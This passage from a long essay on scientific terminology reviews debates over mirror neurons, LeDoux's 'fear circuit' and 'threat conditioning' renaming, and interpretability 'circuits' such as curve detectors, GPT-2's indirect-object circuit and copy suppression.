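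In *Mesmerising mirror neurons*, Heyes (2010) calls the name "evocative" and gives three reasons why the cells fascinated people. First, if they evolved for social life, they seemed to explain what makes humans special. Second, they were small, tidy units, which people like to use to explain messy things. Third, they sounded like telepathy, because watching someone act would put the observer's brain, without a word, into the state that produced the action. Heyes conjectures that the old use of mirrors for divination strengthened this impression. A later section covers experiments on whether such language persuades readers.

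The second reason seems the most important for research. Other cells also have striking responses, such as place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular spot. Neuroscientists usually treat these cells as parts of a larger system and ask how they come to respond as they do. Heyes thought people risked treating mirror neurons as the explanation itself.

### What "action understanding" meant

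The changing meaning of "understanding" probably widened the claim as much as the word "mirror" did. Gallese's 1996 definition covered telling one action from another. A later definition by Fausto Caruana and Gallese, quoted in the review *Dancing in Your Head*, requires a bodily simulation of the other person's action and an awareness that their goals, intentions and emotions lie behind it. A cell could help with the first kind of understanding without contributing to the second.

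In *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”*, Catmur (2014) found that researchers used “action understanding” for at least three processes. If you see a woman pick up a cup, you could perceive that she is using her whole hand rather than her fingertips, identify her goal of getting hold of the cup, and infer whether she intends to drink from it or wash it up. To infer her intention, you would probably look at the rest of the kitchen.

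Catmur was commenting on an experiment by John Michael and colleagues that could have separated these processes. They used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the premotor cortex, then showed people a contextual cue and a video of a hand or mouth action. In the simplest task, people picked out the action they had just seen. A harder task also required them to match the action to its object, and the hardest required the object that suited the context. Disrupting the hand area made people worse at judging hand actions but not mouth actions, and disrupting the mouth area did the reverse.

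This is good causal evidence that the premotor cortex helps people process what they see others do. Michael and colleagues described it as a role in action understanding. But all three tasks required people to perceive the action, and the disruption impaired performance on the simplest task about as much as on the others. Catmur concluded that the premotor cortex was contributing to perception and that this was enough to explain the data. That seems the better reading, although failing to find a difference between tasks can't rule out a small one.

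### Hickok's objections

In 2009 the cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok published eight problems for the theory that mirror neurons produce action understanding. Hickok studied speech and had found that some motor areas are active when people listen to it. Other researchers kept citing this finding as support for mirror neurons, which annoyed Hickok.

If people use one mechanism both to produce an action and to understand it, damage to that mechanism should take away both abilities. Hickok collected studies of people with damage to the areas that produce speech, found that they could still understand it, and concluded that the theory, when applied to how people perceive speech, is "incorrect in any strong form". The studies leave open a weaker form, in which the motor system gives listeners some help when speech is hard to hear.

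Hickok and Marc Hauser also proposed, in an article that Bownds (2010) excerpts, that the cells may help the monkey select its own next action in response to what it sees. They thought this was the natural interpretation for the Parma group, which studied how monkeys use vision to control their movements. The group had passed it over because monkeys didn't seem to behave in the way it required, but newer evidence suggested that they do. This evidence weakens one of the 1996 arguments against motor preparation, though it doesn't by itself explain why the cells stopped firing as the food approached. *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties* raises the possibility that some of these cells help stop the monkey from moving while it watches.

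### Training the mirror to reverse

Many researchers thought of mirror neurons as an inherited adaptation for social life, much as a mirror reflects without having to learn how. Heyes proposed instead that they come from associative learning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. A baby has some cells that respond to the sight of a hand closing and others that make its own hand close. Whenever it watches itself grasp something, both sets are active together and the links between them strengthen. Eventually the sight alone activates the motor cells. For movements we can't see ourselves make, such as facial expressions, the experience has to come from mirrors or other people, as when a parent imitates a baby's smile.

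If this is right, unusual experience should produce unusual links. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested this in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*. They first measured the ordinary effect. While people watched a video of a moving hand, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made their own hand muscles twitch. The little-finger muscle twitched more when they watched a little finger move, and the index-finger muscle twitched more when they watched an index finger move.

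Participants then completed 864 training trials. One group moved whichever finger they saw moving. The other group had to move the index finger when they saw the little finger move, and vice versa. When the researchers repeated the measurement 24 hours later, the first group hadn't changed, but in the second group the effect had reversed. Watching an index finger move now produced the larger twitch in the muscle of the little finger. Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so the difference must have come from how the training paired the movements they saw with those they made.

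Each group had only eight people, and Catmur and colleagues had picked these 16 from 44 volunteers because they showed the clearest mirror effect at the start. People chosen this way tend to show a weaker effect on a second test, but that should have happened in both groups and wouldn't reverse the effect. Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues (2013), in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, found the effect of training again. Brain scans in another experiment showed a similar change after people had learned to lift a foot when they saw a hand lift. Press, Catmur and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI Evidence of ‘Mirror’ Responses to Geometric Shapes*, even trained people to respond to shapes with hand actions and then found "mirror" responses to the shapes.

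Shepherd writes that the finger training caused mirror neurons to switch. This goes beyond the data, because the experiment measured muscle twitches and did not record neurons. But the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the human mirror response is fixed.

The training result is much weaker evidence about what the response is *for*. Hickok argued that the trained people "presumably" didn't start mistaking one finger for the other, so the mirror system can't be what lets us recognise actions. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) objected in *Learning to understand others' actions* that nobody had tested whether the training affected recognition. They also argued that the brain could learn links between seeing and performing actions, then use them to work out what people are doing. Reading is similar, since the brain learns to do it very well without having evolved for it. If a man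 in the street raises his hand, he may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. On their account, the context suggests an intention, the observer's motor system predicts the movement that would follow, and any mismatch with what the observer sees leads to a better guess.

### The broken mirror

Of the claims about mirror neurons, the broken-mirror hypothesis of autism had the most direct consequences for people. The idea was that if mirror neurons let us understand and imitate others, a fault in them might explain why autistic people often find social life difficult. Some early brain-imaging studies found less activity in the relevant areas. Catmur and colleagues noted in 2007 that the cause could run the other way, since a child who pays less attention to other people gets less of the experience that builds mirror responses.

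Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, reviewed 17 neuroscience papers from 2012 to 2018 and found insufficient support for the hypothesis. Several studies measured the mu rhythm, a pattern in the brain's electrical activity that usually weakens when people move or watch others move. One pooled analysis of 66 autistic and 51 non-autistic young people found that the rhythm weakened less in the autistic group when they watched a hand. Two smaller studies found no difference between groups, and a study that used magnetic stimulation on 64 adults also found none. The mu rhythm is also an indirect measure of mirror neuron activity, because attention can affect it.

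One problem with the broken-mirror hypothesis, as Yates and Hobson point out, was that it didn't specify whether autistic people should show too much mirror activity or too little, and researchers had cited both as support. Two later models are more precise. According to one, autistic people differ only in how they copy movements that have no goal, such as a meaningless wave of the hand. According to the other, the mirror system itself works normally, but frontal areas adjust it less to the social situation. Yates and Hobson thought the evidence favoured a combination of the two. The broken-mirror hypothesis did lead to better questions, but it also led people to tell autistic patients and their families for a long time that a part of the brain was faulty.

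Individual behavioural studies point the same way. In *Intact imitation of emotional facial actions in autism spectrum conditions*, Press, Richardson and Bird (2010) found that autistic adults automatically imitated angry and surprised faces much as other adults did. However, a 2025 review, *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism*, still repeats the older idea, along with the broad claims about empathy and social understanding.

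### What was left in 2021

In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2021) reviewed the main claims ten years after a published debate between the leading researchers.

| Claim | Heyes and Catmur's verdict |
|---|---|
| Action understanding | Mirror areas help with low-level processing, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not with inferring intentions |
| Speech | The motor system helps people to tell speech sounds apart in noise, but it is unclear whether mirror neurons have a specific role |
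| Imitation | Strong evidence that mirror areas help people to copy body movements |
| Autism | Studies looked for evidence of a broken mirror and failed to find it |
| Origin | General associative learning is important |

The verdicts mostly concern brain areas that contain mirror neurons, but these areas also contain many other cells, and neither a scan nor a magnetic pulse can separate them. Heyes and Catmur also had a stake in the verdict in the last row, since the associative account is their own. *Mirror Neurons*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats the question of whether genes guide the learning as unsettled.

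The evidence linking mirror neurons to empathy is also weak, according to a review reported in The Psychologist. The review found signs that positive results were more likely to be published, and the reviewers noted that there is no accepted standard for measuring mirror neuron activity in humans.

### Fewer papers, or fewer papers with the name

Sun and colleagues count 4,054 papers on mirror neurons from 1996 to 2024, with a peak of 307 in 2013. Quanta Magazine reports fewer than 150 for 2020.

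Heyes and Catmur took the fall as a sign that the mirror-neuron "brand" was losing its appeal. Gallese attributed it to researchers' fear that a journal will reject a paper with "mirror neurons" in it. He told Quanta that they study the same thing under another name, such as "action observation network". Luca Bonini, who is also at Parma, wrote with colleagues that the field was evolving rather than dying out. Catmur remembers a backlash in which "there was no way you could get money" for such work. A lack of funding would reduce both the research and the use of the name.

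These counts can't show whether research on mirror neurons declined or continued under new names. Sun and colleagues searched for papers that contain "mirror neuron", so they missed papers that use only the new names, which are the ones Gallese has in mind. They also cite a rise in Google Scholar results from 11,000 in 2014 to 58,000 as evidence that the field is healthy, but a cumulative total would normally grow even if interest were falling. A better test would count papers under the old and new names each year and check whether the total fell.

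*The extent of engagement, the means of invention* (Gruber, 2016) examined articles on mirror neurons in the humanities and social sciences and found that the scientific debate was largely absent from them.

### The case for mirror neurons now

None of the criticism applies to the original recordings. Gallese can fairly say that mirror neurons "are alive and kicking", because F5 does contain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

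The defenders also have evidence that the cells respond to more than the sight of a hand. Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *I Know What You Are Doing*, found F5 cells that were active when the experimenter reached behind a screen to grasp something, even though the monkey couldn't see the grasp. They took the broadly matching cells to represent the goal of an action across its many forms. Catmur and colleagues reply that learning could produce the same result, because a hand moving towards an object has so often come just before a grasp. That explains how the cells acquired the response, but the monkey could still use the response to predict what happens next.

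Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia narrowed the theory in 2010, arguing that mirror activity provides a particular kind of understanding, "from the inside", which draws on the observer's own ability to perform the action. This version fits the evidence from Hickok's patients better, because people could lose that kind of understanding and still understand speech in other ways. The critics who had complained of circularity replied that Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia had changed the definition without reporting an experiment that tested the new one. Some newer findings support Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia. The Open Encyclopedia describes evidence that the way a hand moves contains information about what the person intends to do next, which the motor system could in principle pick up.

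Recent recordings in monkeys give conflicting evidence on whether mirror neurons represent an action the same way when the monkey performs it and when it watches it. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, recorded 115 neurons in F5 and 187 in the primary motor cortex. As a group, the F5 neurons represented grasping similarly whether the monkey did it or watched it, while the primary motor neurons did not. But Sun and colleagues cite work by Pomper and others in which most F5 mirror neurons, though active in both situations, encoded watching differently from doing.

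Other recent discoveries in rodents have little to do with grasping. Researchers have found cells in the anterior cingulate cortex that are active both when an animal is in pain and when it observes another in pain. In 2023 a Stanford team reported cells in the mouse hypothalamus that are active both when a mouse fights and when it watches other mice fight, and called them mirror neurons. Hickok objects that mirror neurons were originally defined as motor cells, whereas these are social. The neurologist Emily Wu would rather document which cells have mirror properties, wherever they are in the brain, than argue about which deserve the name. Used that way, "mirror" describes what a cell responds to and leaves its function open, as "grasping neuron" did in 1996.

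## The amygdala "fear circuit": a researcher tries to withdraw the name

Gallese still stands by "mirror neuron", but Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, has tried to withdraw "fear circuit". He helped trace the brain pathways that make a rat freeze at a sign of danger, and for years he called them the fear system. In *Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014), he wrote that this "was a mistake that has led to much confusion".

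### Tone, shock, freezing

To study the freezing, a researcher puts a rat in a chamber and plays a tone that means nothing to it yet. The researcher then plays the tone again and gives the rat a mild foot shock as the tone ends. After one or a few pairings, the rat freezes whenever it hears the tone, and its heart rate, breathing and stress hormones change too. The rat may remember the pairing for life, although the freezing fades if the researcher keeps playing the tone without the shock. Researchers have long called the pairing procedure "fear conditioning".

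The learning depends heavily on the amygdala, a group of small structures deep in the brain. Signals from the tone and the shock meet in one part of it, the lateral nucleus. Before training, the tone activates neurons there only weakly, while the shock activates them strongly. When the two occur together, the connections that carry the tone's signal get stronger, and the neurons make new proteins that preserve the change. Later, the tone alone activates the lateral nucleus enough to trigger activity in the central nucleus, whose outputs produce the freezing and the bodily changes.

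Damage to the amygdala severely impairs these responses in animals, although other regions can partly compensate after a lot of training. Damage further along the pathway impairs some of the responses but not others. Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages*, cite experiments in which damage to the hypothalamus disrupted the automatic bodily responses but not freezing, while damage to the periaqueductal gray, in the brainstem, did the reverse.

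In people, amygdala damage disrupts the conditioned response but leaves the memory of the conditioning intact. Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. These experiments explain well how a brain connects a signal with danger, but none of them measured whether a rat feels afraid.

### How a procedure became a feeling

Early behaviourists wrote about fear without meaning a feeling. John Watson treated it as a reflex, and Edward Tolman as an intervening variable, a shorthand for the relation between a threat and the behaviour that follows. But in the 1940s O. Hobart Mowrer argued that rats learn to avoid a shock because they want to reduce their fear, by which he meant a conscious feeling.

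LeDoux emailed several researchers in the field to ask what they had meant by "fear". The four who replied, including Michael Fanselow, all said they hadn't meant a conscious feeling. Yet papers of the period mention "the frightened rat", and some put "fear" in quotation marks in one sentence but not in another, without explaining why. A reader who didn't know the history would naturally assume that the rats froze because they were afraid. This is surplus meaning, since it goes beyond the tones, shocks and freezing that the researchers recorded.

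LeDoux had tried to prevent the confusion with adjectives. In a 1996 book he called the amygdala's circuits "implicit" and the circuits for conscious fear "explicit". But scientists and journalists still often described him as having shown how feelings of fear come from the amygdala, he recalls in *Semantics, Surplus Meaning, and the Science of Fear* (2017). When researchers reported that a woman without a working amygdala could still feel fear, *Science* and *Nature* covered it under dramatic headlines. LeDoux thought the finding would surprise only people who already believed that the amygdala produces the feeling.

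The name also connected the rat experiments to psychiatry. The thesis *The Advent of Fear Conditioning as an Animal Model of Post-Traumatic Stress-Disorder* traces that model to contacts between American clinicians and memory researchers at a time of strong political interest in the disorder. LeDoux says that funding agencies encourage scientists to promise that work on defensive behaviour in animals will help treat pathological fear.

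### Drugs that worked in rats

In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine, of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), partly blame this assumption for the disappointing record of anxiety drugs. They describe a standard test. Rodents tend to avoid bright, open places, where predators can see them. If a new compound makes rodents spend more time in such places, it becomes a candidate for treating anxiety in people. But clinicians mostly judge a treatment by whether patients say they feel better.

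Their best example is a group of drugs that block receptors for CRH, a stress hormone. Over 20 years of research, manipulating these receptors had replicable effects on rodents' behaviour and bodily responses. The drugs had little effect on patients, even though they reached the receptors in the human brain.

The result fits LeDoux and Pine's account, but drugs can fail in people for many other reasons. Fanselow and Pennington reply that similar animal research predicted the effects of benzodiazepines, which reduce anxiety. Their stronger reply concerns d-cycloserine, a drug meant to help patients learn during exposure therapy that what they fear is safe. LeDoux and Pine report that the first 21 studies showed no overall benefit. According to Fanselow and Pennington, the rat studies had also given mixed results, and showed that fear can return even when the drug speeds up this learning. If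 so, the rat studies predicted the results in patients well, and people had expected too much of the drug.

### The new names

LeDoux proposed keeping "fear" for the feeling of being afraid and renaming everything else. "Fear conditioning" would become "threat conditioning", and the amygdala's "fear circuit" would become a "defensive survival circuit". He also wanted to replace the "central state of fear", which many researchers thought caused freezing, with a "defensive organismic state". This is the combined condition of brain and body in danger, and he thinks it mostly results from fast reactions such as freezing rather than causing them.

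LeDoux considered going back to "defence conditioning", Pavlov's original term. Pavlov thought conditioning transferred a reflex from one stimulus to another, but a rat jumps or runs when shocked and freezes when it hears the tone. LeDoux therefore prefers to say that the tone has become a threat, which he defines as a stimulus that elicits defence responses.

Under this definition, "threat" is an intervening variable, so calling the tone a threat does not explain the freezing. Calling the circuit a "defensive survival circuit" is a stronger claim because it gives the circuit a function. Fanselow has pointed out elsewhere that the basolateral amygdala, which includes the lateral nucleus, also contains cells that help animals seek rewards. "Defensive" is therefore no better than "fear" as a name for the whole region, though it may still suit a particular set of cells.

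### Bodily responses without reported fear

LeDoux and Pine also make a claim about anatomy. In their two-system framework, the amygdala and nearby regions control defensive behaviour and bodily responses, largely without consciousness. Feelings of fear depend on areas of the cortex that also support attention, working memory and other kinds of conscious experience. The amygdala contributes to these feelings indirectly, for example by raising arousal.

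Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which a threatening picture appears too briefly for people to notice it. The amygdala becomes more active and the body responds, but people report no fear. In blindsight, damage to the visual cortex leaves a person unable to see consciously on one side, but a threat on that side can still produce a bodily response without any reported feeling.

Reported fear also often matches other measures poorly. In the 1960s, according to *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, the psychologist Peter Lang found cases in which people's reports of fear didn't correlate well with their heart rate or with what they avoided. Finally, LeDoux and Pine cite patients with amygdala damage who can still feel fear and panic.

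Fanselow and Pennington think a single "central fear generator", of which the amygdala is a major part, produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling. They suggest that the feeling may need a stronger signal from the generator than a racing heart does, so a picture shown very briefly could make the heart race without producing the feeling. They also cite studies in which people's reported fear rose and fell with their sweating and heart rate as they learned and unlearned a threat.

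Their best evidence comes from a patient known as S.M., whose amygdala was damaged on both sides while the rest of her brain was largely intact. Researchers showed her live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and played her frightening films. She never reported more than minimal fear, although she could feel other emotions.

Fanselow and Pennington also looked at the three studies that LeDoux and Pine cite as evidence that people can have feelings without an amygdala. In one, most of the patients had damage to the amygdala on only one side of the brain. In the other two, the patients still had bodily responses as well as feelings. One of these patients panicked after breathing carbon dioxide, a reaction they attribute to the periaqueductal gray. They know of no evidence that anyone has felt fear without some bodily or behavioural response.

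To show that two separate systems exist, researchers would ideally find bodily responses to threat without reported fear, and fear without bodily responses. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is weak, so the two-system framework remains unproven. The first is still enough to support LeDoux's narrower argument about names. If people can respond to a threat without reporting fear, a rat's freezing is not good evidence that it feels afraid.

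Later work suggests that both sides are partly right. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* describes a study by Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues in which reported fear and bodily responses generally correlated but were associated with largely separate brain systems.

### "The psychiatric dark ages"

Fanselow and Pennington worried mainly that if behaviour and bodily responses reveal nothing about fear, researchers can't study it in animals, young children or adults without language. Researchers would have to rely on what people say, which can be wrong. A soldier may play down fear, and somebody who wants a prescription may exaggerate it. Fanselow and Pennington also thought LeDoux's view might influence policy, because NIMH's *Circuitry for Fearful Feelings, Behavior Untangled in Anxiety Disorders* had publicised it.

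This objection exaggerates what LeDoux and Pine proposed. They don't say that the two systems are unrelated. They think animal research is useful for studying symptoms such as avoidance and excessive arousal, and LeDoux calls it "essential".

Another of Fanselow and Pennington's arguments is harder to answer. On LeDoux's account, the same cortical areas produce every conscious experience, from fear to a memory of breakfast, so something else must distinguish fear from the rest. In his diagrams, that seems to be the input from the defensive circuit. If that input is what makes an experience fear, "fear circuit" is not a bad name. LeDoux would reply that people also fear failing an exam or leading a meaningless life, and that some of these fears don't depend on a survival circuit.

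### Six definitions of fear

Mobbs (2019), in *Viewpoints*, asked six researchers to define fear and say how scientists should study it.

| Researcher | What fear is | What animal experiments can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph Adolphs | A state defined by how it helps an animal to cope with danger, distinct from the feeling | Fear itself, often more easily than experiments on people can |
| Michael Fanselow | A system that evolved to protect animals from outside threats, above all predators | Fear itself, and ways to treat it |
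| Lisa Feldman Barrett | Something the brain constructs from past experience to suit the situation | Something about human fear, if researchers allow for differences between species and settings |
| Joseph LeDoux | The conscious awareness of being in harm's way | How brains detect threats and respond, but not how the feeling arises |
| Kerry Ressler | A combination of bodily, behavioural and perhaps conscious responses to a specific stimulus | Circuits and molecules that treatments could target |
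| Kay Tye | An intensely negative internal state that takes control of the rest of the brain | A lot about conditioning with tones and shocks, but much less about other kinds of fear |

LeDoux told Mobbs that much of the disagreement was "semantic", though he didn't think this made it unimportant. This fairly describes his dispute with Adolphs. Both separate the conscious feeling from the state that explains an animal's behaviour, but Adolphs uses "fear" for the state and LeDoux uses it for the feeling. The philosopher Scarantino (2018) agrees with Adolphs here, using emotion words only for states that motivate behaviour, whether or not anyone feels them. This definition would also let people talk about fear in a machine without implying that it feels anything. Whether emotion words imply feeling is also a question for emotion features in language models.

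The dispute with Barrett is about facts. Barrett doubts that the brain has simple, dedicated circuits for defensive behaviour, and thinks it can produce freezing in several ways. If that is right, renaming the fear circuit a "defensive survival circuit" replaces the word "fear" when the mistaken word is "circuit".

Fanselow wants to keep the old name, but he warns against assuming that every experiment with a "fear conditioning" procedure produces fear. Pairing a flavour with a poison makes a rat avoid the flavour but doesn't make it freeze, and a very weak shock may be merely annoying.

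### Did the new names catch on?

The new names came into use to some extent, but they didn't replace the old ones. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot*, a paper on conditioning methods, reports more than 7,000 publications for "fear conditioning" in PubMed since 2000, with a steady increase up to the time of writing. As with mirror neurons, a count for one name doesn't measure how many researchers had switched to another.

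Literature searches give a better idea of how people write. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* searched papers from the six months before March 2019 for "threat conditioning", "threat learning" and "threat extinction" as well as the "fear" versions, presumably to avoid missing papers. Its full title still includes "fear conditioning research". *How adverse childhood experiences get under the skin* lists "fear conditioning paradigms" as a type of "threat learning".

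*The risks of unconcern* goes further and reports that researchers who study the neurobiology of threat tend to avoid words such as "fear" and "anxiety". That may be true of some laboratories, but many papers use these words in their titles.

In animal research, mostly the wording seems to have changed. *The Basolateral Amygdala*, a review, uses "threat conditioning" throughout its description of the method, but the procedure still consists of a tone, a foot shock and freezing. Gu, Piper and colleagues (2019), a team that included LeDoux, used the phrase "defensive responses to learned threats" in the title of a paper on a pathway from the brainstem to the central amygdala. The new words make the claim more precise, but the same experiment could have been published under the old ones.

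The distinction has had more effect on human research, where people can report what they feel. *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* starts from the possibility that different circuits produce the feeling and the defensive response. The study used brain scans to look for a pattern that goes with the feeling, and it describes one spread across the brain. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* uses LeDoux and Pine's argument to urge researchers to consider the outcomes that matter most to patients. Neither idea requires the term "threat conditioning", and Lang was already comparing reported fear with other measures in the 1960s.

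Word choice can still determine whether a hypothesis makes sense. Some animals go rigid when a predator seizes them, and one long-standing explanation is that they are afraid. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* points out that this is incoherent if "fear" can only mean a feeling that someone reports, and adopts a definition closer to Fanselow's so that researchers can keep testing the explanation.

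## Circuits: what the word implies and how it has been tested

LeDoux objected to the word "fear" in "fear circuit", while Barrett objected to "circuit". Interpretability researchers use "circuit" too, and it became the name of a research programme in 2020, when a team at OpenAI published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Most interpretability work at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed to study individual neurons and the weights between them instead. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

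1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They called this "universality".

Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong. They also compared their pictures of neurons with Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope, and described the study of circuits as a "cellular biology of deep learning".

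The comparison to cell biology depends on universality, because cell biology would be a much smaller subject if every species had completely different cells. "Zoom In" had less evidence for universality than for its other claims. It reported a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image models, and called this evidence "anecdotal".

### Seven kinds of evidence for a curve detector

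Olah and colleagues had much better evidence for the curve detectors themselves, which are neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. When they generated images to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible, the images contained curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves activated it, but straight lines and sharp corners did not activate it strongly. As they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually became inactive and the neuron for the next angle became active.

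Three more kinds of evidence came from the connections. Earlier neurons that detect curves at a similar angle excite the curve detector at each point along the curve, and those that detect the opposite angle inhibit it. Later neurons use its output to detect circles, spirals and other curved things. The researchers also set all the weights by hand to carry out the algorithm they thought they had found, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

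These experiments tested nearly everything the name "curve detector" implies. Olah and colleagues still pointed out that they didn't understand many of the smaller weights, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves.

### What "circuit" adds

In their glossary, a circuit is a part of a network, consisting of neurons or directions and the weights between them. By this definition, any small group of connected neurons is a circuit, whether or not it does anything interesting. But people know the word from electronics, where an engineer can take the amplifier out of a radio and test it on a bench, and there is a correct diagram of how its parts connect. A reader who hears that a team has found "the circuit" for a task will probably assume four things that aren't part of the glossary's definition.

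| Implication | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|
| Separable parts | The circuit still does the task after someone neutralises the rest of the network |
| Definite wiring | Different searches find the same components and connections |
| One function | The components do the same job on other kinds of text |
| Completeness | The rest of the network can't do the task without the circuit |

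### Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. The paper examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives every token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the other name's, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

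The parts of this circuit are attention heads, whereas Olah and colleagues had meant features, so the word had already changed its meaning. To find the heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends along one route with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If this reduced the gap between "Mary" and "John", the route mattered. They started at the output and worked backwards. In the example sentence, the heads they found do the following:

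1. At the second "John", **duplicate token heads** attend to the first "John". They pass on the information that this name has occurred before, and where. Some induction heads, which have a section of their own below, provide the same information in another way.
2. At the final "to", four **S-inhibition heads** attend to the second "John" and pass this information to the name mover heads. "S" stands for the subject, John.
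3. Also at "to", three **name mover heads** attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output. Because of the S-inhibition heads, they attend mostly to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested the label "name mover" separately. They calculated what each head with that label would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

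"S-inhibition" is easier to misunderstand. These heads reduce how much the name movers attend to John, rather than directly lowering the logit of "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 description of this circuit that wrongly says the heads "actively suppress" the logit of the subject's name. The mistake may have had another cause, but someone who knew the name and not the experiment would be likely to make it.

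When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, they expected the circuit to fail. The gap between the names shrank by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. They called eight of these "backup name mover heads". These heads were already active before the removal, although "backup" suggests that they were held in reserve. Four already behaved rather like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly attended to John.

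### Three tests of the circuit

The full circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues tested it against three criteria.

**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. The researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and the gap between the model's scores for the two names was still 87% of its normal size. This is good evidence that the 26 heads matter, but it doesn't show that they work alone. The averages still carry information about grammar, including that a name should come next. The researchers also left all the layers of neurons running, and the model couldn't do the task at all without the ones after the first.

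**Completeness** is harder to satisfy. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half of the mechanism. To detect this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$. If $F$ is the average gap between the names, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

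should be small for every choice of $K$. There are about 67 million ways to choose from 26 heads, so they tried a sample. The circuit passed when they chose heads at random or removed a whole class. But when they picked heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is most of the original 3.56. So the circuit is incomplete, and the heads in these sets had no obvious connection with each other that might explain what was missing.

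**Minimality** means that the circuit needs every head. To test each head, they looked for other heads to remove first so that removing that one would have an effect. Removing each head then changed the gap by at least 1% of the gap's original size, though for some heads the change was little more than that.

The completeness test was important for interpreting the first score. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the correct answer, came closer to the model's normal performance than the full circuit, but it failed the completeness test much more easily.

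The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something to Mary. The model preferred "John" in 23% of these passages, compared with less than 1% of the ordinary sentences. An extra mention of John instead of Mary didn't cause this problem. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the prediction about new text was still correct.

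### From "negative name mover" to "copy suppression"

Two heads in the circuit attended to names as the name movers did but lowered the logit of "Mary" instead of raising it, so Wang and colleagues called them "negative name mover heads". They guessed that these heads help the model hedge its predictions, since a confident wrong answer produces a high loss in training.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it works on much more than names. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the same way, it helps the model avoid repeating "Adobe" in a sentence about Adobe users and their passwords.

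To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything it did except copy suppression. They then compared the change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{reduced}}$, with the change when they ablated the head's direct effect on the output completely, $D_{\text{ablated}}$. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The weights support this description. For about 85% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head suppress that token more than almost any other.

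Wang and colleagues described the head correctly for their own sentences. But they built those sentences from 15 templates in which the words to copy were always people's names, so they could not tell whether the head suppressed only names or any copied word. Another team, using sequences of repeated tokens, called similar heads "anti-copying prefix search" heads. McDougall and colleagues think that copy suppression explains both sets of results. They conclude that a component can seem to use an algorithm for one task when it actually does something broader.

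The new name is better because it covers more of the head's behaviour and lets researchers predict what the head will do on text without names. It also helps explain why removing the name movers did so little damage. Once the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress and lower its logit less. This accounts for 39% of the compensation in the Mary-and-John task.

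McDougall and colleagues chose a name, "copy suppression," that describes what the head does and leaves open why it exists. They found that the head makes the model less overconfident, which fits the earlier guess about hedging. They considered describing it as a "calibration head" but thought the change in confidence might be a side effect of suppressing careless copying.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

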